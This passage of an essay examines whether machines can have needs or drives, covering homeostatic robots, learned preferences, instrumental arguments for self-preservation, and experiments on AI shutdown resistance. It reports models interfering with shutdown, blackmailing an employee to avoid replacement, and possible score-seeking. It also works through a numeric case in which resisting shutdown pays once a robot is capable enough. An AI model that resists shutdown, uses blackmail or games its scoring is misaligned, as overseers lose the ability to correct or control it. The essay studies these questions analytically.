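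He also thought needs differ from objectives in how people come to have them. A restless person often doesn't know what is missing until they find it. A man who falls in love didn't need that particular woman before, but afterwards he does, and he feels that he had lacked her all along. A program with a fixed list of objectives can't discover a need this way.

Trained networks have weakened this case considerably. Training affects every parameter of a network, so whatever the network learned to treat as important influences each step of its work, without its consulting a list. Phones now transcribe speech very well, although Dreyfus also argued that complex pattern recognition, including speech recognition, depends on having a body. Sutherland therefore seems to have been right that much intelligence is possible without hunger or thirst.

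But Dreyfus can still ask where the machine's sense of importance comes from. Waltz and Stanfill's system learned that a rash was more informative than a cough because people wanted diagnoses, and people want diagnoses because they fall ill. The task didn't matter to the machine itself. It would have needs of its own only if something could go badly for it. Dreyfus left this possibility open, since he saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body if its components were sufficiently like ours.

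### Machines that can come to harm

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) proposed building machines for which things could go badly. They observed that many researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but do not ask whose goals they are. A living thing's own goals begin with *homeostasis*, the regulation of its body's state within limits that allow it to stay alive, as when a person sweats on a hot day. They proposed that an intelligent machine should likewise have self-preservation as a goal that governs its other goals.

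Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a proposal that draws on soft robotics, which uses flexible materials, some of which can detect damage or repair themselves. The idea is that a robot able to sense threats to its existence would have to develop something like feelings to guide it away from them. But regulation alone is not enough for feelings. In 1954, a machine called the homeostat could restore its own balance to some extent without needing to care about anything.

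Man and Damasio expected such machines to work better in changing surroundings. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a version of this idea in software. Their network had to recognise handwritten digits, but the digits it processed could also affect its ability to learn by raising or lowering its *learning rate*, which is how far each correction moves the parameters. The researchers then changed the labels over time, so that a shape once labelled a three might later be labelled an eight.

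The vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. They also did better when the rate of change varied. This suggests that a kind of self-regulation can help a machine learn, though it is less clear that vulnerability was the reason. A network with outdated knowledge needs to learn faster, and a program that simply raised the learning rate after a run of mistakes might give a similar benefit.

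However, the result complicates the argument from evolution. Zador and LeCun argued that AI would not acquire a survival instinct by accident, but engineers may build one in on purpose if machines with something like it turn out to be more adaptable.

### Whether a simulated need is a need

Conant's program had a number called "satisfaction" that went up and down, and nothing happened to the program when the number fell. Such a number seems too little to count as a need, but it is hard to say how much more would be enough.

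A need has two parts. The first is a control process, in which a signal grows stronger and eventually changes what the system does. A program can have this part as fully as an animal does, just as a simulated calculator really does add. The second is the harm that the system itself suffers if it does nothing. Simulating this harm doesn't produce it, just as a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet, an example from a comment in the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*. When a character in a video game starves, the program that runs the character is unaffected, and the player can load a saved game.

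By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner needs electricity. It monitors its battery, stops cleaning to recharge, and shuts down if it fails to reach the charger in time. But very little depends on meeting this need, because the robot can spend a month with a flat battery and then work as well as before, whereas a cat would die within a month without water. A language model has even less at stake, since its developers can store its parameters and run any number of copies. A robot whose materials decayed unless it maintained them would be much more like the cat.

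The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and doubts that computation is enough. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely if AI continues on its present course, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and casts doubt on whether anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Neither objection refutes Seth's main idea if he means that consciousness depends on certain properties that living things happen to have, but both are more damaging if he means that only living things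 could have those properties.

A machine's reports of its feelings might not settle whether it has drives of its own. In *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, Neven, Read and Rees (2021) sketched a machine that would protect an internal state they thought might be pleasant, and would "report feelings" by matching measurements of that state to English words. But the designers would have chosen which words went with which measurements, so a report of distress would show only that the measurements had changed.

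Neven and colleagues also noted that natural selection acts on behaviour and not directly on feelings. Animals that ate would have survived even if eating had felt unpleasant. They took this as a sign that feelings do influence what we choose. It also means that a machine could behave exactly as if it had a need while feeling nothing. A drive, as a standing source of goals, doesn't require feeling. If Seth is right, the robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger without feeling anything about running out of power.

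### Preferences learned from text

Language models have no bodies to maintain, but they learn from writing by people who do. They may acquire some of those people's preferences, even though natural selection never acted on the models. The argument from evolution is based only on the machine's own history, so it leaves out this route.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) looked for such preferences by asking language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. It mainly examined whether their choices were consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should also prefer tea to juice. If they choose juice over tea, their preferences form a circle. Three pairs of drinks allow eight patterns of choice, two of which are circles, so choosing by coin toss would produce a circle a quarter of the time.

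Circular preferences were rarer in more capable models, and very rare in the best. Mazeika and colleagues could predict most of a capable model's choices by giving each outcome a single number and assuming that the model would tend to choose the outcome with the higher number. Some preferences were unpleasant. For example, a model's choices could imply that a life in one country was worth more than a life in another.

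Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticised this kind of study in *Randomness, Not Representation*, finding that the preferences models express can change with small differences in how the experimenter presents the question. When they re-examined the comparison of lives and let the model answer that the two options were equally good, much of the apparent favouritism disappeared. A person who has to choose between saving a Norwegian and saving a Dane may also pick one, but that choice wouldn't show that they care less about the other.

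Both results can be true, because a model's answers may be consistent within one format and change when the format does. But a drive should be more stable across formats, and it should affect what a system does when nobody is asking it to choose. The evidence so far shows that models can produce an orderly ranking. That ranking might describe what people want, just as a novelist can rank a murderer's preferences consistently without sharing them. Whether it guides the models' actions is a separate question, and few of the choices that Mazeika and colleagues offered had any consequences.

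Besides selfishness, human text describes martyrs, contented monks and many fictional robots that obey. Training on this text doesn't determine which of these a model will resemble, and developers use later stages of training to make it behave like a helpful assistant. If they succeed, the model's knowledge of human drives may only help it understand its users.

### Survival as a means to other goals

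Even a machine with no human preferences might try to survive if survival helped it do something else. Survival would then be an *instrumental goal*, one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot can't win games while it is switched off, so a robot whose only goal was winning would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he predicted that AIs would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly built them otherwise.

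The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He accepted Pinker's main premise, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, but argued that very different goals make many of the same things useful, including survival, resources and keeping one's present goals. A machine that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to count grains of sand would both benefit from more computers. So Bostrom could agree with Pinker that intelligence supplies no goals of its own and still expect most intelligent machines to want to stay switched on.

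Suppose a household robot can bring about four outcomes. Three of them, cleaning the house, weeding the garden and cooking dinner, require it to stay switched on. In the fourth, it is off and saves electricity. If we don't know which outcome its training has led it to rank highest, and we consider all four equally likely, there is a three in four chance that its favourite requires it to stay on. If there were a hundred outcomes and only one involved being off, the chance would be 99 per cent. The robot doesn't have to value survival for its own sake in either case.

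In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined reasoning of this kind by asking what a rational machine would do if its basic desires were chosen at random from all possible ones. He found that it would tend to prefer choices that left less to chance, preserved its desires and gave it more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other things on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. His result about later choices does give the robot some reason to stay on, because it could make no choices once it was off.

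The figure of three in four also depends on how we sample the goals, and nobody picks a robot's goals at random. If its makers trained it to prefer being off whenever its owner wants it off, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the training worked, the chance that it would rather stay on is at most 10 per cent.

The chance also depends on how we count outcomes. The robot might care about the state of the house, not about which job it does. Being off then covers three outcomes, since the owner might clean the house, pay someone else to do it or leave it dirty. If we count these separately, there are three outcomes with the robot on and three with it off, so the chance falls to a half. We can't tell from the example which way of counting is correct.

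A machine that prefers to stay on may still do better by letting its owner switch it off. Suppose a clean house is worth 10 points to the robot. If it allows the shutdown, there is a 95 per cent chance that its owner will later switch it on again and let it finish, so cooperating is worth 9.5 points on average. If resisting would work 80 per cent of the time and otherwise get the robot scrapped, resisting is worth only 8 points, so the robot should cooperate. But if the robot became capable enough to resist successfully 99 per cent of the time, resisting would be worth 9.9 points. A machine could therefore cooperate for years and then start resisting because it had become more capable, even though its goals had not changed.

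All this assumes a machine that plans ahead and understands that someone might switch it off. Deep Blue searched only through chess moves, so it could not plan to prevent someone from unplugging it. Omohundro's "unless" also matters, because Gallow's doubts about random goals and Pinker's confidence in ordinary engineering both depend on how reliably developers can build machines without such drives. Pinker expected plenty of time to learn from experience because AI was progressing so slowly, but progress has since been much faster than he expected.

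### Tests of self-preservation

Since 2025 researchers have tested whether language models already act to preserve themselves. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models simple tasks and let them learn that they would be shut down before finishing. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed not to. The highest rate of interference for any combination of model and instructions was 97 per cent.

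The rates varied greatly with the wording. Models interfered more when the instructions to allow the shutdown were less clear, or when the text suggested that their survival was at stake. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models were trying to reconcile orders to finish the task and to accept the shutdown. When they told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. The interference may therefore not have come from a survival instinct, just as an employee who stays to finish a report after the caretaker has asked everyone to leave may be unsure whose instructions count.

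In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described experiments whose results are harder to explain by confusion about instructions. They placed models from several companies in a fictional firm that planned to replace them, and let them try to prevent this by blackmailing an employee. In one version, the models that resorted to blackmail most often did so in 96 per cent of trials, although nobody had told them to protect themselves.

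The blackmail may instead have been role-play. The scenario resembled a thriller, and a network that has learned from thrillers may continue it as one. But the model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail about 6.5 per cent of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was a test, compared with about 55 per cent when it wrote that the situation was real. If it had only been acting out a story, recognising the story as invented should not have made so much difference. However, what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what produced its behaviour, as Haiku's false account of its own arithmetic showed.

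Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared studies of scheming by AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were often fond of their animals and made too much of striking anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the AI studies, including weak controls and a readiness to describe behaviour in terms of human motives. The comparison is a warning about method, and doesn't show that the models lack such motives.

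In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry contrasts the goals of evolved creatures, which stay the same across situations, with the narrow goals of programs, which depend on context. A reader in a discussion at Human Progress applied this to the shutdown tests, arguing that the models have no lasting goal of staying alive because the same models that resist in one set-up comply in another. Someone who replied agreed about that, but denied that today's models need such a drive.

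The varying rates are good evidence against a strong, fixed drive to survive. They are weaker evidence against any drive at all, because human drives also depend on context. A hungry guest waits for the host to start but would eat right away if alone in a kitchen. We attribute both actions to hunger because the person keeps trying to get food by whatever means the situation allows. These experiments don't show that kind of persistence in models. Convincing evidence of self-preservation would be a model that gives up other things to stay on across many unrelated tasks.

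They do show that a machine can resist being shut down without having a lasting drive, and this may be just as bad for the person trying to switch it off.

### An interest in scores

Training could also produce a drive unrelated to survival. Suppose a developer rewards a system for high scores on thousands of different tasks. Knowing how the developer scores them would help with nearly every task, so training could make the system seek that information even when nobody has asked it to.

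Similarly, wanting sugar once helped our ancestors get enough energy, and people now want it whether or not they need the energy. Samuel would have called the system's interest in the scoring a subsidiary intention, but that interest could lead to actions the developer did not intend.
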